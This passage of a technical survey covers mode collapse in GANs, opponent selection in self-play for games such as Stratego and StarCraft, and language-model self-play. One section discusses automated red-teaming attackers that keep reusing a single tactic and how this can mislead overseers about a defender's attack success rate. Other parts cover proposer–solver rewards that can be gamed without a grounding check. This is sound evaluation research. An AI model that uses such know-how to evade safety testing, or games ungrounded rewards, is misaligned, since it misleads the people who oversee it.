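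Precision measures quality, as the share of generated images that resemble real ones. Recall measures coverage, as the share of real images that resemble something the generator makes. A collapsed generator can have high precision but low recall. Metz and colleagues tested something close to recall. For each of a set of real training images, they searched for the random input that made the generator's output most similar to it. Of the four GAN versions they compared, the standard one gave the closest match for only 0.63% of the images. A bad match may mean that the search failed, not that the generator can't make the image.

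### The birthday-paradox test

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, proposed a test that does not require a list of kinds. It uses the fact that a group of just 23 people has a better than even chance of containing two with the same birthday. If a generator chooses evenly among $N$ images, the probability that a batch of $s$ images contains no duplicate is about

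$$e^{-s^2/2N}.$$

This equals ½ when $N$ is about $0.72\,s^2$. So if roughly half of all batches of size $s$ contain a duplicate, the generator can produce on the order of $s^2$ distinct images.

A generator's outputs are almost never identical in every pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A program picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person decides whether any pair shows the same image. A better similarity program could only find more duplicates, which would lower the estimate.

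Arora and Zhang tested three GANs on CelebA, a set of just over 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. For DCGAN, a standard design of the time, and for a variant that mixes three generators, batches of about 400 contained a duplicate at least half the time. This suggests that each could produce about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains. For ALI, which also trains a network to turn images back into the generator's inputs, duplicates appeared that often only in batches of about 1,000, which suggests a million distinct faces.

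On CIFAR-10, they tested a generator that takes the class as an input, and the results varied widely by class:

| Class | Batch size for a duplicate about half the time | Implied number of images, $s^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, frogs | 50 | 2,500 |
| Cats, trucks | 100 | 10,000 |
| Horses | 200 | 40,000 |
| Dogs | 300 | 90,000 |
| Aeroplanes, birds, deer, ships | 500 | 250,000 |

The generator made fewer distinct car images than the 6,000 in the dataset. The duplicates it produced looked quite different from the closest training images, so it was not simply copying them.

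When Arora and Zhang also varied the size of DCGAN's critic, the estimated number of distinct faces grew almost in proportion to the critic's size before levelling off. This fits the earlier theorem about what limited critics fail to detect, although Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude.

The test can greatly underestimate the number of images if some are much more common than others. If one image makes up 10% of the output, a batch of 20 has a 61% chance of containing it at least twice, however varied the other 90% is. That repetition is still a fault worth finding, but $s^2$ is then not a good estimate of how many images the generator can make. The test also needs sharp images. When Arora and Zhang tried it on images of bedrooms, the most similar pairs were corrupted images that shared a noise pattern, and the result was inconclusive.

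Arora, Risteski and Zhang later proved, in *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, that the training objective of systems like ALI, which add a network to invert the generator, cannot rule out severe collapse either. ALI's higher estimate therefore doesn't show that the added network solves the problem.

### Anticipating the critic's reply

Metz and colleagues' remedy, unrolling, brings training closer to the min-max order. Before each generator update, the program makes a temporary copy of the critic and trains it for $K$ steps. It then calculates how a change in the generator would affect the payoff, including its effect on those $K$ steps. With $\theta$ for the generator's parameters and $\phi_K$ for the copied critic's, the gradient is

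$$\frac{d f}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \phi_K}\,\frac{d\phi_K}{d\theta}.$$

An ordinary GAN uses only $\partial f/\partial\theta$, even if its critic takes several steps per generator step. The added product accounts for how the critic would change in response to the generator. In the four-cluster example, it reduces the gain from moving all outputs to D, because the critic would then lower its scores for D. After the update, the program discards the copy and trains the real critic as usual.

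On the circle of eight clusters, ten unrolling steps were enough for the generator to spread out and match the data. On StackedMNIST, Metz and colleagues used small networks because reasonably large ones covered all 1,000 combinations without unrolling. The table gives the average number of combinations covered.

| Critic's size relative to the generator | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
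|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 65 | 236 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 524 | 732 | 817 |

Unrolling helped most when the critic was weak, but doubling the critic's relative size helped more than ten unrolling steps did. The drop from 628 to 524 modes after one step could be due to chance, because the standard error of the first figure is 141. The computation needed for each generator update grows in proportion to the number of unrolling steps.

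### Judging batches and remembering earlier models

A critic that sees one image at a time cannot detect that the generator keeps repeating itself. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) introduced minibatch discrimination, in which the critic still classifies each image separately but also receives a measure of its similarity to the rest of the batch. If the real data has four equally common clusters, eight real images all come from a single cluster only once in 16,384 batches on average, so a generated batch drawn from a single cluster is easy to reject. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) uses a simpler signal, the standard deviation of the critic's features across the batch.

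PacGAN instead joins several images into one input, and the critic decides whether they are all real or all generated. Comparing two generators for the four-cluster data shows why this penalizes collapse. One has lost cluster D and produces the other three equally often. The other covers all four clusters unevenly, with 37.5% each of A and B and 12.5% each of C and D. Their total variation distances from the data, the gap that the best critic can find, are as follows.

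| Generator | Critic sees one image | Critic sees two images |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster D missing | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| All clusters, uneven shares | 0.25 | 0.31 |

A critic that receives single images can penalize two generators equally even when only one of them misses a cluster of the data, while a critic that receives pairs penalizes that generator more. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their method adds parameters only to the critic's input layer, and they found that two or three images per input gave good results. With pairs, their generator covered all 25 clusters of a test grid.

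Keeping earlier models, as in the Fictitious GAN of Ge and colleagues, works differently. It reduces what the generator can gain by returning to clusters it has abandoned. In the four-cluster example, once the stored generators have covered all four clusters equally often, the best critic scores every cluster ½. Fictitious GAN covered all eight clusters on the circle, but its results on photographs are less convincing. On CIFAR-10 it raised the Inception score, which uses an image classifier to rate generated images, from a published 6.16 to 6.63, but Ge and colleagues' own reproduction of the ordinary GAN scored 6.72. Memory limited them to five stored models in the experiments on photographs.

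### Attackers that repeat themselves

Like a generator, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning is scored on an average over separate outputs. If the defender is fixed, a successful pattern never stops working, so training doesn't push the attacker to find another. For example, the attacker that Liu and colleagues trained against a fixed defender came to rely mostly on one tactic.

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If $\pi_0(x)$ is the original probability of a prompt $x$, $r(x)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best attacker uses the prompt with probability proportional to

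$$\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

As an invented example, take ten equally common patterns of attack. One always succeeds, and the other nine succeed 90% of the time.

| What the attacker is trained to do | Share of attacks that use the best pattern |
|---|---|
| Maximize success | 100% |
| Maximize success with a weak penalty ($\beta = 0.02$) | 94% |
| Maximize success with a stronger penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) | 23% |
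| Use each pattern in proportion to its success | 11% |

A small advantage can therefore hide nine other weaknesses from the developer. A stronger penalty prevents this, but it also keeps the attacker close to prompts the original model would have written.

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) instead adds a reward for novelty. The method compares each prompt with the attacker's earlier ones, in wording and meaning, and gives a higher reward to prompts that differ. As in Fictitious GAN, the stored history makes returning to an old pattern less rewarding. The paper reports wider coverage than earlier reinforcement-learning attackers achieved, without a loss of effectiveness. But the attacker's variety is limited by what the similarity measure can recognize. If the measure treats two phrasings of the same trick as different, the attacker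 can earn the novelty reward without finding a new weakness.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, by Beutel and colleagues, separates the goal of an attack from its method. A language model first writes a varied list of goals and a way to check whether each has been met. The attacker then receives one goal at a time, so it cannot earn the full reward by always pursuing the easiest one. It makes several attempts in a row and earns a higher reward when a new attempt differs in style from the previous ones. The variety of goals depends on the model that wrote the list, so the attacker does not target kinds of harm that the list omits.

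*Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning* (2024) uses a method called GFlowNet to train the attacker to sample prompts in proportion to a reward, then trains it further on the successful prompts. This gives less successful patterns a share of the attacks, as in the last row of the table. The share shrinks as the reward rises more steeply with success, and a steep enough reward concentrates the attacks again.

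The Self-RedTeam results suggest that a defender that also learns can make the attacker repeat itself less, because old attacks stop working. But if the defender loses its resistance to old attacks while learning to stop new ones, the attacker can rotate through the same few patterns, as the four-cluster example illustrates.

### A low success rate from a collapsed attacker

The attack success rate is the average of the success rates for each tactic, weighted by how often the attacker uses it. Suppose one familiar tactic works against a defender 1% of the time and nine others each work 40% of the time. An attacker that uses the familiar tactic for 90% of its attacks and spreads the rest evenly over the others succeeds 4.9% of the time. An attacker that uses all ten equally succeeds 36.1% of the time. Training the defender on the first attacker's prompts could lower the 4.9% without making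 the other nine tactics less effective.

Repetition also makes the effective sample smaller than the number of attacks. If 300 independent attacks all fail, an overseer can be 95% confident that the true success rate for attacks of that kind is below about 1%. But if the 300 prompts are variants of three patterns, and all variants of a pattern succeed or fail together, there are only three independent tests, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of 63%.

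An overseer should therefore ask for the success rate and number of attempts for each tactic, not just the overall rate. If nobody has a list of tactics, the birthday test can help. If half of all batches of 20 attacks contain two that use the same trick, the attacker has only a few hundred tricks or relies heavily on a few of them. Neither check covers tactics the attacker never tried, so the overseer also needs attacks from people or from attackers trained in other ways.

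## Choosing opponents: self-play when no strategy beats all others

In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go, and beat a leading program in each. Training against the latest version works well when a player who beats it usually beats the older versions too. In games where such a player often loses to older versions, a developer has to choose opponents more carefully or change the payoffs.

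### Where the pressure comes from

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment (Baker and colleagues, 2020) shows how productive self-play can be. A team of hiders and a team of seekers moved around a simulated space with boxes and ramps. The hiders gained when all of them were out of sight and lost when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite payoff. The payoffs did not directly reward either team for using the boxes or ramps.

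The hiders learned to block doorways with boxes. The seekers then learned to push a ramp against a wall and climb over, so the hiders began putting the ramps out of reach before the seekers could move. In a more open space, the seekers discovered that a quirk of the simulator let them ride on top of a moving box, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes in place.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, attribute this kind of progress to the game's rules. The rules fix which actions are legal, what each action does and who has won, so an opponent can stay challenging only by getting better. Li and colleagues add that when one model plays both sides, the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner.

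A close match also gives the strongest training signal. The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, models the chance of winning, $p$, as an S-shaped function of the difference in ratings. The slope of that curve is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This product is 0.25 in an even match and about 0.01 for a player who wins 99% of the time, so the same small improvement in rating changes that player's chance of winning about 1/25 as much. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) gives this as the reason training against a fixed weak opponent stalls.

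### Rock, paper, scissors, rock

Suppose a developer trains each new player of rock-paper-scissors to beat the last one. If the first player always shows rock, the second learns paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each new player beats its predecessor in every round, but every player also loses every round to some opponent. A developer who tracked only the win rate against the previous version would wrongly conclude that the players were improving.

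A game is intransitive if strategy A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The resulting cycle appears even when every player is an exact best response to the one before, so it is different from the spiralling of parameters under gradient steps.

Few games are pure cycles. Let $\phi(v, w)$ be the probability that player $v$ beats player $w$, minus ½. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that any such game splits into two parts:

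$$\phi(v, w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v, w).$$

The rating $f(v)$ is the average of $\phi(v, w)$ over all opponents $w$. The difference between two players' ratings is the skill part, and the remainder $c$ is the cyclic part. The cyclic part averages to zero for every player, so any advantage it gives against one opponent is offset by disadvantages against others. For example, three hypothetical players might have ratings of +10, 0 and −10 percentage points.

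| Match | First player wins | Edge over 50% | Skill part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 85% | +35 | +10 | +25 |
| B against C | 85% | +35 | +10 | +25 |
| C against A | 55% | +5 | −20 | +25 |

A has the highest rating but loses most of its games against C, which has the lowest. The ratings also depend on which players are in the population. If the developer adds a second copy of C, B's rating rises above A's, although none of the players plays any differently.

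*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) proposes that the games people play are typically shaped like a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of cycling among strategies at that level. The top is narrow at both ends because terrible players lose to nearly everyone and there are few ways to play superbly. It is wide in the middle because competent players can have many styles that beat one another. If this is right, a learner needs the most varied opponents in the middle of training, and self-play that gets past this stage may have little trouble later.

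### Fictitious play: training against the whole past

Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, is one way out of the cycle. At each step, the player finds the best response to an equal mixture of all past strategies, then adds that response to the mixture. The Fictitious GAN of Ge and colleagues adapts this method to image generators.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player starts with rock, then plays the best reply to all its own past moves, switching when two replies are equally good. It plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, rock three times, paper three times and so on. The counts of the three moves never differ by more than two, so each move's share approaches one third. After 100 rounds, the best reply to the whole history earns only 0.01 points per round, while the best reply to the latest move earns 1.

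Storing past networks, as the Fictitious GAN does, takes a lot of memory. Neural fictitious self-play, an alternative described in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022), trains a second network to imitate the average of the past best responses, but the imitation introduces errors.

### Policy-space response oracles: weighting the past

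An equal mixture includes weak early players that a strong opponent would never use. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, can weight the opponents by an equilibrium instead. A policy is a complete way of playing, such as a trained network. The loop is:

1. Play every policy in the population against every other and record the average payoffs in a table.
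2. Compute a Nash equilibrium of the table, which assigns a probability to each policy.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
4. Add it to the population and repeat, until a new policy can no longer gain.

Take a version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock wins two points from scissors. The entries are the payoffs to the player on the left.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
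|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| **Paper** | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −2 | +1 | 0 |

If the population starts with rock, the first new policy is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium between these two puts all its weight on paper, and the next policy is scissors. With all three, the equilibrium is 25% rock, 50% paper and 25% scissors. Every reply to this mixture earns zero on average, so the loop stops. An equal mixture would be exploitable, since rock earns a third of a point per round against it.

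The game is symmetric, so both players have the same options and swapping seats swaps the payoffs. According to *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), two players in such a game who start identically and use the same update always have the same strategy, so one copy can represent both.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a population that stops growing at the equilibrium may still be poor at exploiting an opponent who always plays rock. Their variant, rectified Nash, trains each policy in the mixture only against those it already beats or ties. Training policies against those that beat them makes the population less diverse. For example, a rock policy trained against paper turns into something like scissors, and the population loses its rock specialist.

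"Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games" tested four ways of choosing opponents on Colonel Blotto and on Lotto, a smoother game of the same type. In Blotto, each player divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. To compare two populations, each played its best mixture of policies against the other. With the same number of training runs, rectified Nash did best in both games. Training against the equilibrium mixture and training against the equal mixture did about equally well, and self-play against the latest version came last.

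Part of that gap arises because self-play delivers only its final player, while the other methods deliver a collection. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept all the players from self-play too, self-play still did worst in Lotto, though by a smaller margin. In Blotto it slightly beat both kinds of mixture, so keeping the old players mattered more in that game than training against them.

### AlphaStar's league

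DeepMind's AlphaStar (Vinyals and colleagues, 2019) applied a related idea to StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Perolat and colleagues describe the method as inspired by PSRO, but with several agents training at once against a changing mixture of all the policies so far. The agents started by imitating human games, and the league gave them three roles:

- Main agents are the players the developer wants to keep. They play against themselves and against past members of the league, and they meet the opponents they lose to more often.
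- Main exploiters play only against the main agents. Their job is to find a flaw in the current ones, even with a strategy that would fail against anyone else.
- League exploiters play against the whole league and look for weaknesses that all its members share.

The developers reset exploiters to the imitation network from time to time so that they would find new flaws. In rock-paper-scissors, if the main agent drifts towards rock, an exploiter learns to play paper, and the main agent has to deal with paper before it can drift any further. An exploiter that loses to most of the league can still be useful, because its purpose is to make the main agent lose games when it has a weakness.

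AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top human league, placing above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals and colleagues also compared ways to choose opponents while keeping the rest of the training the same. Plain self-play produced a highly rated agent, but that agent was more likely to lose to its own earlier versions than agents trained with the other methods. An agent can therefore have a high rating against current opponents even if it has forgotten how to beat earlier ones.

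### DeepNash: changing the payoffs so that one policy converges

Training a population takes a lot of compute, and finding a best response to a mixture of networks requires a full training run. Perolat and colleagues instead trained a single network, DeepNash, whose current strategy should converge, so they did not need to average its past strategies. DeepNash plays Stratego, in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns the type of an enemy piece only when it fights one of their own.

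The method, Regularized Nash Dynamics, gives each player a reference strategy and charges it for departing from it. If $r$ is a player's original payoff, $\pi$ its strategy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its reference, and $\pi'$ and $\pi'_{\text{ref}}$ are the opponent's, the new payoff for actions $a$ and $a'$ is

$$r - \eta \log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi'(a')}{\pi'_{\text{ref}}(a')}.$$

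Each player's penalty for departing from the reference strategy is added to the other player's reward, so the modified game is still zero-sum. With this penalty, learning stops cycling and converges exponentially fast to a single fixed point. That point is not an equilibrium of the original game, because the penalty keeps the players closer to the reference. The program therefore makes the fixed point the new reference and repeats the process.

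Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using $\eta = 0.2$ and reference strategies that both play heads 99.9% of the time. They give the first resting point, and the same formula gives the later ones.

| Resting point | Even shows heads | Odd shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| First | 90% | 26% |
| Second | 47% | 39% |
| Third | 48% | 50% |
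| Fourth | 50% | 50% |

A larger $\eta$ makes each resting point easier to reach but keeps it closer to the old reference, so the program needs more rounds. The sequence of resting points provably converges to an equilibrium in games small enough to analyse exactly. For a network that plays Stratego, the evidence is only empirical because nobody can compute a best response to the network.

Rare blunders were one practical problem. Because a network gives every legal move some probability, an opponent can prolong the game with harmless waiting moves until the network blunders. DeepNash therefore also trained with its least likely moves removed.

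In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online platform, and took third place in its rankings. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) question how much the games against humans show, because most strong players had left Gravon by 2022 and the remaining opponents did not know they faced a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

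### Stratego for a few thousand dollars

Sokota and colleagues built a Stratego system, Ataraxos, that also penalizes departures from a reference, but the reference for its moves is near-random play and never changes. The penalty and the size of the updates both start large and shrink during training. The penalty damps the cycling, and reducing it over time lets the network move away from random play. The network remained weak when the penalty faded too slowly. When it faded too quickly, the network improved fast at first, then lost the variety in its moves and often became easy to exploit.

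Ataraxos also searches during a game. A second network guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program plays out each candidate move under many of these guesses. It then makes one more damped update to its strategy, for that decision only. Search raised the system's Elo rating from 2,095 to 2,218, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of games against the version without search. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the searched strategy close to the network's own, the rating fell to 1,733. The search used the network to simulate the opponent, so without the penalty it found moves that worked against the network but failed against other opponents.

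Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. This was a harder test than DeepNash's because Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses and was paid for each win or draw. Still, the result is evidence about just one person's ability to find a flaw. Visitors to the 2025 world championship won only 2 of 40 games against Ataraxos.

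| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Games of self-play | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Training examples | 5 to 10 trillion | About 50 billion |
| Estimated training cost | $3 to 4.5 million | Under $8,000 |

The cost estimate for DeepNash uses 2025 prices and one developer's memory of how long training took, but the difference in the number of games shows that cheaper hardware explains only part of the saving. Damping also explains only part of it, because Ataraxos trained only on moves that turned out much better or worse than expected, which made each training step about 2.5 times faster and improved the final player. The two systems never played each other because DeepNash's code no longer runs.

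*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) suggests that some games with hidden information need less special treatment. Its agent learned Generals.io, a real-time strategy game, through what the paper calls plain policy-gradient self-play, with a reward based only on winning or losing. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and it led all ten weekly rankings of a two-month trial. As in AdvGame, a running average of the network's weights performed better than the latest weights.

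### Cost, guarantees and a third player

The guarantees in the table hold for small two-player zero-sum games in which the program can compute exact responses.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost in a large game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play against the latest version | None if the game has cycles | One network |
| Fictitious play | The average approaches an equilibrium | All past networks, or one that imitates their average |
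| PSRO with equilibrium weights | An equilibrium once no new policy gains | One training run per policy and a table of all pairs |
| League | None | Many networks training at once |
| Regularized Nash Dynamics | The current strategy approaches an equilibrium | One network and its reference |

PSRO's guarantee is the least practical of these for a game like Stratego. Perolat and colleagues note that the number of policies needed for an optimal mixture can grow exponentially with the number of situations in the game. For a new two-player game, the recent results support starting with a single network and some damping. A league makes more sense if exploiters keep finding serious flaws in that network. Even superhuman programs can have such flaws, as attacks on Go programs have shown.

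With three players, even an exact equilibrium strategy protects a player much less than it does with two. Suppose three people each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two gives each of them a point. Everyone showing heads is an equilibrium, and so is everyone showing tails. But if a player from a training run that settled on heads joins two from a run that settled on tails, it loses two points every round. Randomizing is not safe either. If the other two secretly agree to make the same random choice each round, the third player differs from them half the time and loses a point per round on average, whatever it does. Neither problem can arise in a two-player zero-sum game.

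Self-play can still produce strong players in such games. Sokota and colleagues also trained a version of Ataraxos for *dou dizhu*, a card game in which one player faces a team of two who cannot see each other's cards. Over 10,000 deals, with each program taking both roles, it beat the best earlier program, PerfectDou, by an average of 0.2 points per deal.

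## Tying self-play to a true score: language models that play games and set tasks

Ataraxos could learn from games against itself because the engine that applied Stratego's rules got every result right. Developers who use self-play on a language model usually want it to reason better about mathematics or programming, not to win games. Some have the model play simple text games and hope that the skill carries over. Others have it write tasks for itself and solve them. This keeps training closer to the goal, but it needs a reliable way to check both the tasks and the answers. Without one, a model can earn the highest reward while almost all its answers are wrong.

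### SPIRAL: three small games

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation game. In each game, one model played both sides and reasoned in writing before each move. The training data contained no mathematics problems.

Because moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline, a running average of past returns, for each game and role. When Liu and colleagues trained without baselines, the model's reasoning before each move gradually shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks ended at 40%, compared with 47% with baselines.

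The next table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, six of them in mathematics. The middle column shows what the same models gained by imitating 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

| Model | Before | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
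| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The large gains are all on base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The last two models had already been trained to follow instructions or to reason, and they gained 2 points or less. Self-play may therefore partly replace ordinary training that a base model lacks. The game results fit this explanation. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, SPIRAL's model won 59.5% of its games on average, the base model 18.7%, and an ordinary instruction-tuned model 57.6%.

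Training against an opponent that also learns did help. A model trained against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off. A model trained against random moves did not improve, so the gains do not come from just any reward. The self-play model kept winning 50–52% of games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues read this as continued learning, but a model that had stopped learning would also win about half.

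To find out what carried over from poker to mathematics, the researchers had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions. These results fit the idea that habits from poker spread to mathematics, but a model can also learn to split a problem into cases without playing poker.

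### GameSmith: most of the gain comes before self-play

GameSmith, a system by Li and colleagues, starts from SPIRAL's three games and adds new games and a stage of imitation. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, first plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to reproduce its reasoning and moves, which is a form of distillation. The smaller model then plays against itself. For comparison, Li and colleagues also distilled Qwen3-32B's answers to ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics, using the same amount of text. The scores are means over 13 benchmarks.

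| Model | Before | Distilled: ordinary problems | Distilled: SPIRAL's games | Distilled: GameSmith's games | GameSmith, after self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 19.4 points, 17.0 from distillation and 2.4 from its own self-play, so most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning from the teacher's games and kept only the moves, the score fell to 28.8. Training on the teacher's answers to ordinary problems would have given 15.3 points without any games. Those problems came from datasets with known answers, however, while games have the practical advantage of needing no answer key.

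A larger supply of games helps only if each game's code applies the intended rules. In GameSmith, one language model writes the rules and another writes the code, inside a template whose reward code it cannot change. A model from a different family then programs the game again from the rules alone. The system rejects the game if the two versions differ on who won any test game. This produced 26 new games and, with the original three, 336 variants. Training on 23 families of games instead of 4, with the same amount of training data, raised the mean score from 59.1 to 63.5.

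With so many variants, SPIRAL's baselines have few past results to average. GameSmith instead combines two estimates:

$$b = \frac{K\,\bar y + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa}.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average return in the $K$ other episodes of the same game and role in the batch, and $m$ is a prediction from the game's rules and size, fitted on earlier batches. The constant $\kappa$ sets the weight of $m$, and the two estimates count equally when $K = \kappa = 4$. GameSmith also subtracts an estimate of how good the current position is. On Qwen3-4B-Base, self-play with SPIRAL's baselines added 0.2 points to the distilled model, while the new method added 2.4.

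### How far the gains reach mathematics

The evidence for transfer to mathematics depends heavily on the model. When Li and colleagues applied SPIRAL's games and baselines to Mistral-Nemo after distillation, its mean score went from 43.1 to 42.9. On Qwen3-4B-Base, distilling GameSmith's games raised the mathematics average from 32.5 to 45.7, while distilling the ordinary problems raised it only to 40.6, even though 43% of them were competition mathematics.

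The base model's score also depends on how researchers test it. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Liu and colleagues measured 33.3% for Qwen3-4B-Base and 41.8% after SPIRAL. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, report 41.0% for the same base model, and Dineen and colleagues report 20.6%. The spread between these baselines is more than twice SPIRAL's gain. Liu and colleagues compared their models under one protocol, so the spread does not show that the gain is an artefact. But a base model that scores badly because of the prompt or answer format can improve a lot without learning any mathematics.

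### Paying a proposer and a solver

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to both write and solve programming tasks. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and Python computes the output. As solver, it must predict the output, find an input that gives a stated output, or reconstruct the program from examples and a description. Python checks the answer in all three cases.

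R-Zero (2025) trains two networks that start from the same model. It uses mathematics questions in ordinary language, so Python can't check the answers directly. Instead, one of the networks, the solver, answers each question several times, and R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct.

Let $s$ be the solver's success rate on a task, which in R-Zero means the share of answers that match the most common one. Absolute Zero's proposer gets $1 - s$, or 0 if every attempt fails. R-Zero's proposer gets the smaller of $s$ and $1 - s$, minus a penalty for repetition. The solver gets 1 for each success in both systems. Leaving out the penalties, including Absolute Zero's for wrong and badly formatted answers, the average payoffs are:

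| Success rate $s$ | Proposer, Absolute Zero | Proposer, R-Zero | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cannot occur | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In Absolute Zero, the players' payoffs are opposed on every task that the solver sometimes solves, because they add up to 1. Both players get nothing on an impossible task, which removes the proposer's incentive to write one. The proposer's payoff is highest for tasks that the solver almost always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. In R-Zero, the payoffs are opposed only when $s$ is above one half. Below that, both players gain from more agreement.

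Absolute Zero started from a single program that returns its input. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks and from 56.6 to 61.6 on three coding benchmarks. Its combined score was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best model of the same size trained on thousands of human-selected problems. But Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the instruction-tuned model, already scored 37.0 in mathematics, so some of the 15-point gain probably reflects ability that the coder model already had but did not show before this training. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 16.0 to 19.2, less than the 20.5 it reached with human-selected problems.

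### Survive or Collapse: removing the gate

Absolute Zero rejects a proposed program if it fails to run, uses unsafe packages, or gives different outputs when run twice. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, studied what happens without such a filter, which they call the data gate. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself, and varied three parts of the system:

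- With the gate on, a task enters the training pool only if its program runs and gives the same output twice. With the gate off, any task that the system can parse enters.
- A grounded solver earns 1 when its answer matches Python's output. A self-consistent solver answers each task 16 times, and each answer earns the share of the 16 that agree with it.
- The proposer earns one minus the solver's pass rate. A grounded proposer's tasks use Python's output as the correct answer, while an ungrounded proposer's tasks use whatever output it claimed.

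They ran seven of the eight combinations, then repeated them in an invented language of 15 arithmetic and logical operations, in which every valid expression evaluates to exactly one integer. Before training, the model's accuracy was about 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the invented language.

| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Accuracy, Python | Accuracy, invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
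| On | Grounded | Self-consistent | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistent | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistent | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistent | 0.007 | 0.18 |

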